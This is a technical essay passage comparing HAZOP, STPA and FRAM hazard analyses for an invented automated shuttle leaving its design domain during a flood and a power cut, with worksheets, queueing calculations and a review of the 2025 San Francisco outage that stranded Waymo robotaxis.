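Two of the filters would damage an analysis of excursions. Bagschik and colleagues counted leaving the system's boundaries as a single failure and, in line with ISO 26262, discarded every event that contained more than one failure. This removed 1,296 events from the mode in which the truck follows at a distance. It excludes cases where the truck misses an object in weather outside its boundaries, although bad weather is a likely reason for missing one. Applied to the shuttle, it would delete excursion B, in which the signals, the street lighting and perhaps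 the mobile network fail at once.

The other filter removed 2,664 events from each automated mode because they had the truck moving at 80 km/h, and automated operation was limited to 10 km/h. This assumes that the truck keeps to the limit, but a truck that broke it would be outside its domain. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives the complete assessment of the same truck and includes the safety goal that the truck must not exceed its maximum speed. But a team that relied on the filtered database would not have found the need for this goal there.

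Bagschik and colleagues kept their scenes coarse partly because a very detailed scene is improbable, which lowers its exposure rating and so can lower the safety integrity level that developers must meet. The shuttle analysis has the same reason to use only two values per boundary. If a team split "flooded underpass" into ten bands of depth, every band could look too rare to address.

### What the sensors report

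A vehicle's software decides what to do using a *world model*, much like the process model in STPA, and has nothing else to check that model against. Molloy and McDermid define a *hazardous internal system state* as one in which the model differs significantly from the real world. The difference must be significant because every model is slightly late and imprecise. The definition also covers errors about the vehicle itself, such as whether its brakes work.

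The rain sensor is right, but the shuttle's model of the road ahead is wrong, so the team should apply the guide words to the model. Molloy and McDermid do their analysis at this stage, after the system has interpreted its sensor data and before it makes a decision.

They went back to the standard guide words because SHARD assumes simple data and a camera image is not simple. They dropped "before" and "after", added "intermittent", and reinterpreted the rest:

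- **No:** the system misses a relevant element.
- **More** and **less:** it identifies too many elements, or too few.
- **As well as:** it identifies something that isn't there. A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck.
- **Part of:** it misses an element that is there, such as a pedestrian partly hidden by another.
- **Other than:** it classifies something wrongly. A Tesla took the moon for an amber traffic light.
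- **Reverse:** a value has the wrong sign, so that a pedestrian who is approaching seems to be moving away.
- **Early** and **late:** it identifies an object sooner than necessary, or too late for safe behaviour.
- **Intermittent:** an object comes and goes, or its classification keeps changing.

Several of these guide words overlap, as Molloy and McDermid concede, and experience may reduce them to false positives and false negatives. But "intermittent" is worth keeping. In the seconds before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, its software repeatedly reclassified her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would continue along the turning lanes, when she was walking across the road.

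The worked example is a car with automated lane keeping, broken down into functions such as lane centring by camera and distance keeping by radar. The worksheet covers every deviation on a motorway, on a main road and in town. If the system recognises an extra area as drivable, the car may drive onto the hard shoulder on a motorway or onto the pavement in town.

Another entry is "less" applied to the predicted curvature of the lane. A car moving at speed *v* round a bend of radius *r* has a sideways acceleration of

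*a* = *v*² / *r*

and Molloy and McDermid use a limit of 3 m/s² for normal operation. Suppose that the car is doing 90 km/h (25 m/s) and reads a bend as having a radius of 250 m. It expects 2.5 m/s² and keeps its speed. If the true radius is 150 m, staying in the lane takes 4.2 m/s².

Applying "reverse" to the distance of the vehicle in front gives a value that places that vehicle behind a sensor that only faces forwards. This leads to a simple requirement that the system detect and reject impossible values. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to such values. They also point out that malfunctions of this kind have got into vehicles already on the road, in answer to the objection that competent engineers would catch these problems anyway.

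The causes column is the weakest in their worksheet for analysing excursions. It lists "environmental factors" as a single line, among entries such as a malfunctioning camera. The row for an extra drivable area lacks even that line, although flood water that looks like wet tarmac would cause this deviation. A team should replace "environmental factors" with the relevant conditions from its inside/outside table.

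CV-HAZOP, which Oliver Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, covers the surroundings more fully. It applies guide words at every stage from the light source, through the air and the objects, to the camera and the algorithm, and produces a checklist for judging whether a set of test images is varied enough. Applying "more" to a surface's reflectivity would suggest both the flooded underpass and the mirror that two workers carried across the street.

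### The surroundings themselves

Guide words for functions and sensing do not prompt a team to consider events in the robot's surroundings, such as a flood. In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues at Bristol Robotics Laboratory spent six sessions applying the SHARD guide words to the tasks of a robot waiter that fetches drinks in a café. The words worked well for finding internal errors but did not help the team identify what the robot might meet. The team's discussions kept turning to the café, because nobody could judge how bad a collision would be without knowing whether the robot had hit a chair or a child.

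Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that a robot has *mission tasks*, such as taking an order, and *non-mission tasks*, which it must perform to exist safely in its surroundings. For example, a robot waiter has to cope with a guide dog asleep in the aisle, even though the dog has nothing to do with serving drinks. They suspect that non-mission tasks make up most of what an autonomous robot must be able to do.

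Earlier robot studies had the same gap. Dogramadzi and colleagues reviewed a hazard analysis of a robotic walker that can cross a room to its seated user, and found that the analysis listed no hazards involving anything unrelated to the walker's task. Jérémie Guiochet, who worked on that analysis, later set out its method in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016). The method applies guide words to standard software diagrams of what the robot and the person do, and Guiochet reports that robot manufacturers now use it. Analysts can start very early in development, but they can apply guide words only to interactions that the diagrams include.

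The Bristol group's remedy, *Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis*, uses categories of surroundings as its guide words. There are 13 of them in three groups:

- **Environmental features:** terrain areas, terrain surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, and anything else in the background.
- **Obstacles and simple objects:** point-like, linear, surface and volumetric.
- **Agents:** simple automatic machines, autonomous systems, animals and humans.

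For each category, the team lists what is in the environment, how the robot should interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, and what would reduce the harm.

The trials were small. At a workshop in 2011, a group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter and recorded, among other things, that spilt drinks or broken glass could make it slip and lose track of its position. Another group considered fires and vertical drops for a search-and-rescue robot. One session became "a little chaotic" because the instructions did not make clear that the group should finish each row before starting the next. The largest trial was a student's dissertation on a robot that guides elderly people round a care home. The student worked mainly by brainstorming, without surveying a real care home, and produced a list that included spilt marbles, visitors' children playing with the robot, and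 staircases that the robot might mistake for a wall.

Participants said the method made them consider things they might otherwise have missed. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) also reports mostly positive reactions from later workshops, but the participants were mainly robotics researchers and students. Nobody in these trials compared the method's findings with those of a team using ordinary guide words on the same robot.

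The 2014 paper argued that the categories were logically complete, since everything a robot perceives is either background or an object, and every object has a shape. Harper, who worked on both papers, later accepted with Caleb-Solly that the set "lacks any objective proof of completeness". The shuttle's case gives one reason to doubt that it is complete, because flood water fits the terrain surfaces category but a failed electricity supply has no shape and isn't visible to a camera.

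Alternatively, analysts can apply the standard HAZOP guide words to the design domain and treat each limit as the intent, since the limits state what the developers expect of surroundings they didn't design. The limit on standing water is 5 cm, so "more" gives the flooded underpass. "No" applied to working signals gives the dark junction, and "part of" gives a junction where the vehicle signals work but the pedestrian signals don't. Molloy and McDermid had reason to drop "after" for perception, but for weather it leads directly to excursion A, where water remains after the rain has stopped.

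### A worksheet for the shuttle

The rows below use all three adaptations. H-1 means the shuttle is too close to avoid a collision, H-2 means it is in water or on a surface where it cannot steer or brake, and H-3 means it is standing in a dangerous place.

| Row | Element and intent | Guide word and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard now | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surroundings, A: at most 5 cm of water on the road | More: 30 cm in the underpass | Blocked drain, or power cut stops the drainage pump | Loses steering and brakes (H-2) | Dispatcher can close the underpass, if told | Install a depth gauge |
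| 2 | Surroundings, A: water clears as the rain stops | After: water remains when the rain has ended | Storm outpaces the drains | Sets off into the water (H-2) | None; the rain sensor correctly reads zero | Keep the underpass closed until someone checks it |
| 3 | Sensing, A: identifies the road it can use | As well as: includes the flooded stretch | Still water resembles wet tarmac | Enters at 30 km/h (H-2) | None | Test with images of deep water |
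| 4 | Sensing, A: detects water in time to stop | Late: detects it at 25 m but needs 34 m | Dip in the road hides the water | Enters at 22 km/h (H-2) | None | Limit the approach to 24 km/h |
| 5 | Function, A: stops before water of unknown depth | Part of: slows but keeps going | Software treats "unknown" as "passable" | Enters slowly and stalls (H-2, H-3) | None | Require a stop unless a measurement shows 5 cm or less |
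| 6 | Surroundings, B: signals work | No: every signal is dark | Power cut | No rule for who goes first (H-1) | Cameras may detect a dark signal | Decide what the shuttle does at a dark junction |
| 7 | Surroundings, B: signals direct the traffic | Other than: a police officer directs it by hand | Power cut | Moves against the officer's gesture (H-1) | Remote assistant, if the network holds | Agree with the police how to stop a shuttle |
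| 8 | Sensing, B: reports the state of the signal | Intermittent: alternates between dark and red | Headlights reflect in the unlit lamps | Stops and restarts in the junction (H-1, H-3) | None | Hold the "dark" verdict until the dispatcher confirms that power is back |
| 9 | Function, B: stops and asks for help | As intended: all ten shuttles do so at once | Power cut | Last one waits 27 minutes and may block a fire engine (H-3) | One assistant | Choose waiting places clear of traffic; put a second assistant on call |
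| 10 | Function, B: moves off when the way is clear | Early: a pedestrian is still crossing | Power cut leaves the network overloaded, so the assistant approves from an old picture | Hits the pedestrian (H-1) | Shuttle's own cameras, in poor light | Require the shuttle to confirm a clear path itself |

Several rows repeat findings from the recognition grid or the STPA. The police officer in row 7 and the action in row 6 are new. The row 6 action is a decision someone must make rather than a proposed fix, and the developer cannot properly analyse the functions in rows 9 and 10 until it is made.

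### The size of the study

*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes the usual approach in related work as combining operational scenarios with every identified failure. The numbers multiply quickly. Suppose that the shuttle's team takes five functions (follow the route, stop, resume, give way and ask for help), eight guide words (the standard eleven without "reverse", "before" and "after"), and the twelve domain attributes:

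5 × 8 × 12 = 480

For each cell, the team considers what happens if one function deviates in one way while one attribute is outside its limits. At five minutes a cell, the study takes 40 hours of meetings, or 240 person-hours for a team of six. Analysing the 66 pairs of attributes would add 2,640 cells and 220 hours of meetings.

Teams can reduce this work in several ways. Molloy and McDermid suggest noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result, as "less" often does after "no". Filters like those for the motorway truck can remove meaningless combinations, such as failing to detect an object where there isn't one. Grouping attributes by their effect saves the most work. With the three groups used for the STPA (road impassable, other people unpredictable, help unavailable), the 480 cells fall to 120 and take ten hours.

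Any cut can remove a deviation that matters. Limiting the guide words to eight already excludes row 2 of the worksheet, which needs "after", and row 8, which needs "intermittent". Bagschik and colleagues also considered grouping scenes into equivalent classes, but saw that it would be difficult to prove that no hazardous event is lost. A quick check is to discuss in full a random sample of the deleted cells, perhaps 20. If even one turns out to matter, the rule that deleted it needs to be reviewed.

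Software can generate the cells, but the meetings are still needed. Stolte and colleagues point out that someone has to assess each generated scenario by hand.

### Combined causes, delayed effects and the people in the room

HAZOP examines one deviation of one element at a time, so it is poorly suited to a power cut, which can cause several deviations at once. The worksheet lists a power cut as a cause in rows 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10. A team working row by row might propose five separate remedies, several of which rely on a mobile network that is also failing. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that connected sensing systems are prone to common-cause failures and complicated interactions, but leave that analysis to future work.

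One partial remedy is to sort the finished worksheet by its cause column and discuss all the rows for a power cut as one event. Another is to use the findings to build a *fault tree*, a diagram that shows which combinations of causes produce an outcome. Dogramadzi and colleagues describe doing this for their rescue robot, although they started from a failure analysis rather than a HAZOP. Their analysis covered hardware faults and human errors in one task, driving the robot remotely. The diagram gave useful insight, but calculating probabilities from it was much harder because nobody had good failure rates for the software or for human error. Both remedies work only on causes that the team has already written down.

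Delayed effects are also easy to miss, because "late" covers an action that comes too late, but no guide word prompts the team to consider what a deviation will cause later. The waiter study recorded one such case, a fall over a doorstep that damages the robot's sensors and creates a hazard later. Suppose the shuttle crosses 15 cm of water without incident, but silt gets into its brakes. The excursion ends within a minute, and the brakes fail the next morning on a dry road, well inside the design domain. Adding the question "What is different an hour later, and a day later?" to each row would catch some of these cases but make meetings longer.

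The most persistent criticism of HAZOP is that the results depend on who takes part. Even a capable group can miss a lot at first. The contributors to the motorway truck analysis had between one and more than ten years' experience, and the truck did little more than follow another vehicle slowly, but they still found it hard to consider everything relevant and needed several rounds. They added one safety goal, keeping the anti-lock function working, only in a later round, although it was closely related to one they already had. Stolte and colleagues warn that using only expert knowledge could lead to missed scenarios and unsafe systems.

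Defenders of the method reply that this is why it calls for a mixed team. In the care-home study, Dogramadzi and colleagues attribute some questionable entries to a student working mostly alone, and they recommend including domain experts. For the shuttle, adding a dispatcher who has worked through a blackout could improve the analysis more than adding another guide word.

Stolte and colleagues also describe a stopping test proposed by Johansson. Experts challenge every hazardous scenario on the list, and if this produces no new safety goals, the list is probably complete. The test is useful, but if the same experts wrote the list, a lack of new goals may mean only that they have run out of ideas, so a fresh group would be better.

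Harper and Caleb-Solly read UK law as requiring a developer to show that it reduced risk so far as was reasonably practicable, with evidence that stands independently of the people who produced it, so they do not think a good team is enough. They hope to rebuild their categories on a formal classification of everything that can exist in an environment, which would let a developer show that it had considered every category, if not every instance. They examined several existing classifications, but none had all the properties they needed.

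## Applying FRAM: how ordinary variations combine

FRAM suits the power cut in excursion B better than HAZOP because the analyst starts with the links between activities rather than single deviations. During the cut, the shuttles, the remote assistant, other drivers and the police all keep operating, each a little differently from usual. The analyst works out how those differences affect one another.

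Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021) summarise the method from Hollnagel's 2012 book in *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*. FRAM is based on the premise that success and failure have the same origin. People constantly make approximate adjustments to suit current conditions, and these adjustments are usually why work goes well. Occasionally several of them combine into an effect much larger than any one would suggest, in the most extreme case an accident. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*.

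### Functions, couplings and four steps

A *function* is something that has to happen for the work to succeed, such as answering a request for help. The analyst describes it by six aspects:

- **Input:** what starts the function, or what it works on
- **Output:** what it produces
- **Precondition:** what must be true before it can start
- **Resource:** what it needs or uses up while it runs
- **Control:** what regulates it, such as a rule or a plan
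- **Time:** limits on when it happens or how long it takes.

A *coupling* exists when the output of one function serves as any of the other five aspects of another function. In the usual diagram, each function is a hexagon with an aspect at every corner, and each coupling is a line between two corners.

The analysis has four steps.

1. The analyst identifies the functions and their couplings.
2. The analyst describes how each output varies. The simple version covers timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise).
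3. The analyst follows the variations along the couplings. A function that receives a late or imprecise output may amplify the variation, damp it or pass it on unchanged.
4. The analyst looks for ways to manage the variation. The aim is to damp it, because removing it altogether would also remove the adjustments that make everyday work succeed.

The first step depends on the difference between *work as imagined*, the job as manuals and managers describe it, and *work as done*, what people actually do. The shuttle's manual might require the assistant to check all the camera views before she approves a crossing. On a busy evening, she may check only the front view and the pavement on the near side. An analyst who reads only the manual would model the assistant as slower and more careful than she is.

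### Putting the design domain into the model

Most FRAM models contain an implicit design domain, although FRAM itself has no such concept. The analyst divides functions into *foreground functions*, which may vary, and *background functions*, which stay stable and form the model's boundary. Keeping the signals powered, draining the road and lighting the street would normally be background functions. By leaving them in the background, the analyst assumes that the shuttle is inside its design domain.

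To analyse an excursion, the team can write each domain limit as a precondition or resource of the function that depends on it, and add the function that supplies it. The team then moves that supplying function to the foreground, sets its output to "not at all" and follows the consequences along the couplings. At each affected function, the team also asks what the people involved would do to keep the operation going.

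The choice between precondition and resource matters because a precondition has to be true only when a function starts, while a resource has to last until the function ends. If the team enters the mobile connection as a precondition for crossing a junction, the model will not show what happens when the connection drops halfway across.

### Excursion B in eight functions

The model below assumes the provisional rule from the HAZOP. Under this rule, a shuttle stops at a dark junction, asks for help, and crosses once the assistant has approved and the shuttle's own cameras show a clear path.

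| Function | Input | Precondition | Resource | Control | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Supply electricity (power company) | Demand | – | Substation | Grid operator | – | Mains electricity |
| F2 Assign right of way (signals) | Arriving traffic | – | Mains electricity (F1) | Signal plan | Fixed cycle | Red or green light |
| F3 Drive to the next junction (shuttle) | Last junction crossed (F6) | – | Battery charge | Route map | Timetable | Shuttle at the line |
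| F4 Ask for help (shuttle) | No usable light (F2) | Shuttle at the line (F3) | Mobile network (F1) | Rule to ask when unsure | – | Request |
| F5 Answer the request (assistant) | Request (F4) | – | Her attention; pictures over the network (F1) | First come, first served | About a minute | Approval |
| F6 Cross the junction (shuttle) | Green light (F2) or approval (F5) | A gap in the traffic (F7) | Street lighting (F1) | Traffic law | – | Junction crossed |
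| F7 Take turns (drivers and pedestrians) | Arriving traffic | Room to move (F8) | Street lighting (F1) | Lights (F2), or custom | – | Gaps in the traffic |
| F8 Keep the junction clear (police) | Report of a blockage | – | Officers | Emergency priorities | – | Room to move |

F1 appears in the rows of five other functions, so a reader can use the table to find the shared cause, which the STPA control structure did not show.

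With F1 set to "not at all", the signals go dark at once. The shuttles ask for help at every junction instead of occasionally. Drivers who can barely see one another leave less regular gaps, so a shuttle with an approval may still have to wait. The mobile network, running on backup batteries, delivers pictures late. Each shuttle at the line also takes up road space, so other drivers have less room to take turns and leave fewer gaps for the next shuttle. This last coupling forms a loop (F6 to F7 and back), which a team working through a list row by row could easily miss.

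The table cannot show how bad the delay becomes. For that, the team has to calculate.

### When the assistant runs out of time

Suppose that each of the ten shuttles normally drives for 30 minutes between requests, and that each request takes the assistant one minute. Ignoring any queue, she is busy for

10 × 1 / (30 + 1) = 32%

of her shift, which looks comfortable and may even look wasteful. With the signals dark, each shuttle drives for only 4 minutes between requests. If nobody ever waited, ten shuttles would generate 10 / (4 + 1) = 2 requests a minute, twice what she can answer.

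She is now almost never idle. She gets back to the same shuttle about once every 10 minutes, because she has ten one-minute requests to answer in each round. The shuttle drives for 4 of those minutes and stands for the other 6. In general, once the assistant has no spare time,

standing time = *NS* − *D*

where *N* is the number of shuttles, *S* the time per request and *D* the driving time between requests.

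The table gives results from a standard queueing model in which driving times and request times vary randomly around their averages. Standing time includes the minute the assistant spends on the request.

| Driving time between requests | Assistant busy | Standing time per request | Shuttles standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 32% | 1.4 minutes | 0.4 |
| 15 minutes | 59% | 2.0 minutes | 1.2 |
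| 9 minutes | 83% | 3.0 minutes | 2.5 |
| 4 minutes | 99% | 6.1 minutes | 6.0 |

Halving the driving time from 30 to 15 minutes delays each shuttle by about another half a minute per request, which nobody would notice. In the last row, six of the ten shuttles are standing in the road at any moment, even though no part of the service has failed and the shuttles and the assistant are all following the rules exactly.

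The calculation also shows resonance between two variations. Suppose late pictures stretch each request from 60 to 90 seconds. This adds about a minute to the standing time on a normal day, but five minutes in the power cut, for a total of 11. If each request took three minutes, the shuttles would stand for 26 minutes at every junction.

A small trial would not have revealed the problem. Three shuttles with one assistant would each wait for about a minute and a half at a dark junction, and the developer could reasonably conclude that the rule works. The rule becomes dangerous as the fleet grows, even if the shuttle and its software stay the same.

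The model treats the shuttles as independent, but real shuttles arrive in groups and block one another. It also leaves out the possibility that the assistant might approve several crossings at a glance. The exact minutes therefore matter less than the sharp rise once the driving time falls below about 9 minutes.

### What people do to keep things moving

The assistant sees the list of waiting shuttles grow and starts to answer faster. If she cuts each answer from 60 to 40 seconds, the standing time halves from 6 minutes to 3, and on most nights nothing would go wrong. But she would have used those 20 seconds to look along the far pavement. The pressure to hurry is thus one more cause of UCA-12, the mistaken approval in the STPA.

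A new instruction to take the full minute would restore the six-minute wait and the pressure that comes with it. Step 4 of FRAM points to changes that reduce the pressure instead. The figures below come from the same queueing model, with the signals dark.

| Change | Standing time per junction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 minutes | – |
| Assistant answers in 40 seconds | 3.0 minutes | Less careful approvals |
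| Shuttles ask half as often | 3.4 minutes | Shuttles cross more junctions on their own judgment |
| Half of the shuttles park | 2.2 minutes | Passengers need another way home |
| A second assistant joins | 1.9 minutes | Both assistants rely on the same mobile network |

In these conditions, ten shuttles make about 60 crossings an hour in total and five make 48. Parking half the fleet therefore reduces the service by only a fifth and gives the town back most of its road space. A dispatcher who knew this could start parking shuttles as soon as the requests began to rise.

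FRAM adds less to the analysis of Excursion A, the flooded underpass, because most of the danger lies in the depth of the water and the speed of the shuttle. It still helps to explain how the dispatcher learns about the flood. "At most 5 cm of water" is a precondition for driving through the underpass, and the drainage pump supplies it. When the pump stops, the news officially reaches the dispatcher through the council, after a member of the public reports it, and short delays at each stage can add up to an hour. Work as done may be quicker. Suppose that bus drivers warn one another by radio, and that the dispatcher, a former bus driver, keeps a radio on her desk and closes the underpass within minutes, a practice no manual mentions. If the shuttles later replace the buses, the warnings end and the underpass becomes more dangerous, although nobody has changed the shuttle, the pump or the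 procedure.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A real power cut tested a similar arrangement. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars standing in traffic. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked during smaller outages.

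Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. Waymo detected some dark signals as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and responses slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

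This resembles the shuttle model. A cautious rule that suited a small fleet was applied to a large one, the trouble started late and grew quickly, and Waymo does not blame a vehicle fault. Waymo gives no waiting times in its answer about the outage, so nobody can check the model's figures against it. The model takes the rate of requests as given, so it cannot explain why that rate jumped at 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed. Nightfall is one possible reason. Growing congestion is another, since a crowded junction presents a car with more ambiguous situations.

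Staffing figures are scarce too. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people were on duty at any given time to help its worldwide fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, which would mean at least 35 per assistant. Even if all 70 had worked only on the San Francisco outage, each would have had up to 12 vehicles to look after.

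Accounts of the number of stranded cars differ. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, by at most 829 vehicles, and says some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. It reports that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. At most 63 stops therefore ended with someone retrieving the car, which matches the 63 retrievals in the SFCTA account.

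The power cut also showed how efforts to compensate can run into the same bottleneck. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the surge in requests for its slow responses, both to its cars and on its hotline for emergency services. A city employee spent nearly an hour on hold with the company, according to testimony in Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Police helped to move cars at at least four junctions. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, resorted to texting the locations of blocked streets to Waymo's co-chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle story, puts his message about a blocked fire engine at 5.46 p.m. The co-chief executive's message that every location was clear came at 8.24 p.m., although she wrote that the cars had gone before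 7.

The worst effects fell on people who had nothing to do with the taxis. SFCTA attributes a 40-minute ambulance delay to the stopped cars and reports that they also blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In FRAM terms, a delay in crossing junctions had fed back into the supply of electricity.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants operators to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, whereas William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the cars would have coped better with less human involvement. The shuttle figures partly support both views, because adding an assistant and halving the requests each shorten the wait considerably. If the mobile network failed, however, extra staff could not have reached the cars. CBS News reports that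 the cars lost their connection, but Waymo does not mention this in its answer about the outage. The high share of cars that eventually drove on suggests that most either remained reachable or did not need help.

Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often, and it has added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert may be the more useful change, because it does not require anyone to foresee the cause. In the shuttle service, an alert set at one request per 15 minutes of driving would sound while the assistant was only 59% busy, leaving time to call a colleague.

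Neither change deals with cars that block each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the assistance system treats every car as a separate case. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that on 4 July 2026, crowds, road closures and heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in the same city, and some stood so long that their batteries ran out. In the shuttle model, battery charge is a resource for driving to the next junction, and a team would probably have left it in the background. The mayor then called for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher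 robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### FRAM studies of automated driving

Analysts have used FRAM widely in aviation, healthcare, industrial plants, shipping and railways, but seldom for road traffic. Grabbe and colleagues used it to compare a human driver with a Level 4 automated car when overtaking on a straight rural road. The model covers four vehicles: the overtaking car, the vehicle it passes, which is travelling at 80 km/h, a vehicle behind, and an oncoming vehicle travelling at 100 km/h.

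The researchers modelled work as imagined from an existing analysis of driving tasks. To model work as done, they had ten people drive the scenario in a simulator from the position of each of the four vehicles, describing their actions aloud. They also paused the drive five times to ask what each person would do next. The combined model has 285 functions and 799 couplings.

A second simulator study, with 30 drivers and an eye-tracker, measured how much drivers' performance varied. In lane keeping, for example, a driver who corrected only after leaving the lane counted as "too late". The simulator could reliably measure only a few functions, mostly physical actions, so Grabbe and colleagues interviewed another 30 people, who estimated how often they performed each driving task early, late or imprecisely. For the automated car, they asked twelve experts to choose the most likely timing and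 precision of each function. The comparison is therefore between drivers' opinions of their own performance, supplemented by some measurements, and engineers' opinions of near-future technology.

*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* lists 34 critical functions. Ten of them are critical for both the human driver and the automation, including judging whether it is safe to overtake and merging back into the lane. Grabbe and colleagues conclude that developers should pursue adaptive automation that works with a person, rather than full automation. The evidence for such a broad recommendation is thin because it comes from one manoeuvre and relies on expert opinion about the automation's performance.

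The study's scenario also falls within any plausible design domain, with a dry road, sunshine and an unobstructed view. The model does include functions for the weather and the road, such as providing a clear view ahead, and a study of excursions from that domain should vary these functions.

A 2021 study by Hirose and colleagues comes closer to the boundary of the design domain. It used FRAM to analyse what happens when a Level 3 car has to return control to its driver at short notice. The shuttle's assistant has the same task as that driver, but works remotely and is also responsible for nine other vehicles.

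### Objections to the method

Critics object that two analysts can produce different FRAM models of the same work. To address this, Grabbe and colleagues had two researchers build models separately and then merge them, and seven human-factors experts reviewed the result. The planned workshop proved inefficient, so the review took three meetings of two and a half hours and a final one of two hours. Software then checked the model's syntax and logic. These precautions catch careless errors, but the experts were reviewing a finished model, and it is easier to comment on what a model contains than to notice what it lacks. A consistent model of excursion B that left out the mobile network could likewise pass the software checks.

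FRAM is also basically qualitative. The overtaking study, which builds on earlier research by Patriarca and colleagues, scores variations by giving an output 1 if it is on time, 2 if it is too early, 4 if it is too late and 5 if it does not occur at all. It combines these scores with measures of how central each function is in the network, using weights that Grabbe and colleagues describe as subjective. Such scores can help a team decide which of 285 functions to discuss first, but they are a poor guide to the size of an effect, because an approval scores 4 whether it is two minutes late or twenty. The scoring rules also treat lateness as amplifying variation through every kind of coupling, so the scores have no equivalent of the 9-minute threshold in the shuttle's queue. A team will learn more by using FRAM to find the coupling that matters and then choosing a calculation that fits it, such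 as the queue calculation used for the assistant or a calculation of stopping distances for two vehicles meeting in the underpass.

The hardest objection to answer is that FRAM has no rule for when to stop adding functions. Every function has preconditions and resources, each supplied by another function with preconditions of its own. Analysts can stop by treating the suppliers as background functions, but they may then overlook a domain limit. Choosing one scenario in advance helps, although analysing a single overtaking manoeuvre still produced 285 functions.

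For excursions, a team could stop adding functions once every domain limit has a supplier in the model and every affected function has someone who might compensate. The eight functions of excursion B meet both conditions but omit the fire brigade. To catch such gaps, the team can ask who else needs each output. Drivers taking turns at a junction need "room to move", but so do ambulances and fire engines, especially a fire engine on its way to a burning substation.

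## What each method finds, and how to choose or combine them

The FRAM model left out the fire engine, but the HAZOP worksheet includes it in the row where all ten shuttles stop and request help at the same time. Each of the three analyses has findings that the other two lack. In the table, A is the flooded underpass and B is the power cut.

| Finding | STPA | HAZOP | FRAM | What explains the difference |
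|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: The assistant approves a crossing from an out-of-date picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three examine late information |
| A: The shuttle sets off into the underpass after the rain has stopped | Yes | Yes | Partly | FRAM covers how the dispatcher hears about the flood, but not the monitor's wrong verdict |
| A: It detects the water too late to stop | Yes | Yes | No | The FRAM analysis has no function for detecting water |
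| A: It stops in the water when it could drive out | Yes | No | No | STPA asks when each command is dangerous, including "stop" |
| A: It stops on the slope, then rolls into the water | Yes | No | No | STPA asks whether a command ends too soon |
| A: It brakes on mud and cannot stop in time | Yes | No | No | STPA includes correct commands that the vehicle fails to carry out |
| B: It moves against a police officer's hand signal | No | Yes | No | "Other than" makes the team imagine what replaces the signals |
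| B: Nobody has decided what it should do at a dark junction | No | Yes | No | HAZOP cannot start without a stated intent |
| B: Waiting shuttles leave fewer gaps for the next one | No | Partly | Yes | HAZOP records the queue, and FRAM follows its effects back to the start |
| B: The assistant hurries as requests pile up | Partly | No | Yes | FRAM asks what people do to keep the work going |
| A: Bus drivers' radio warnings end when shuttles replace the buses | No | No | Yes | FRAM looks at work as people actually do it |
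| A: Silt from the water makes the brakes fail the next day | No | No | No | None of the methods has a standard prompt for delayed effects |

This example is invented, so it illustrates these differences without proving them. A "no" means only that the finding did not come up. For example, a HAZOP team that applied the guide word "less" to the force holding the shuttle on the slope would have found that the shuttle could roll into the water. The STPA findings were also already known when the HAZOP and the FRAM began, which probably made the results more alike than if three separate teams had produced them.

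The example also takes both excursions as known from the start, which hides STPA's lack of a procedure for finding contexts.

### Studies that apply two methods to one system

A fair test of the methods would give separate teams of equal size and experience the same system and the same number of hours, then count the hazards each team found. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) came fairly close. The system was a fleet of autonomous machines that carry containers around a port, on roads shared with trucks, manually driven machines and people on foot. Three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP. The teams agreed on a description of the system and took a similar amount of time.

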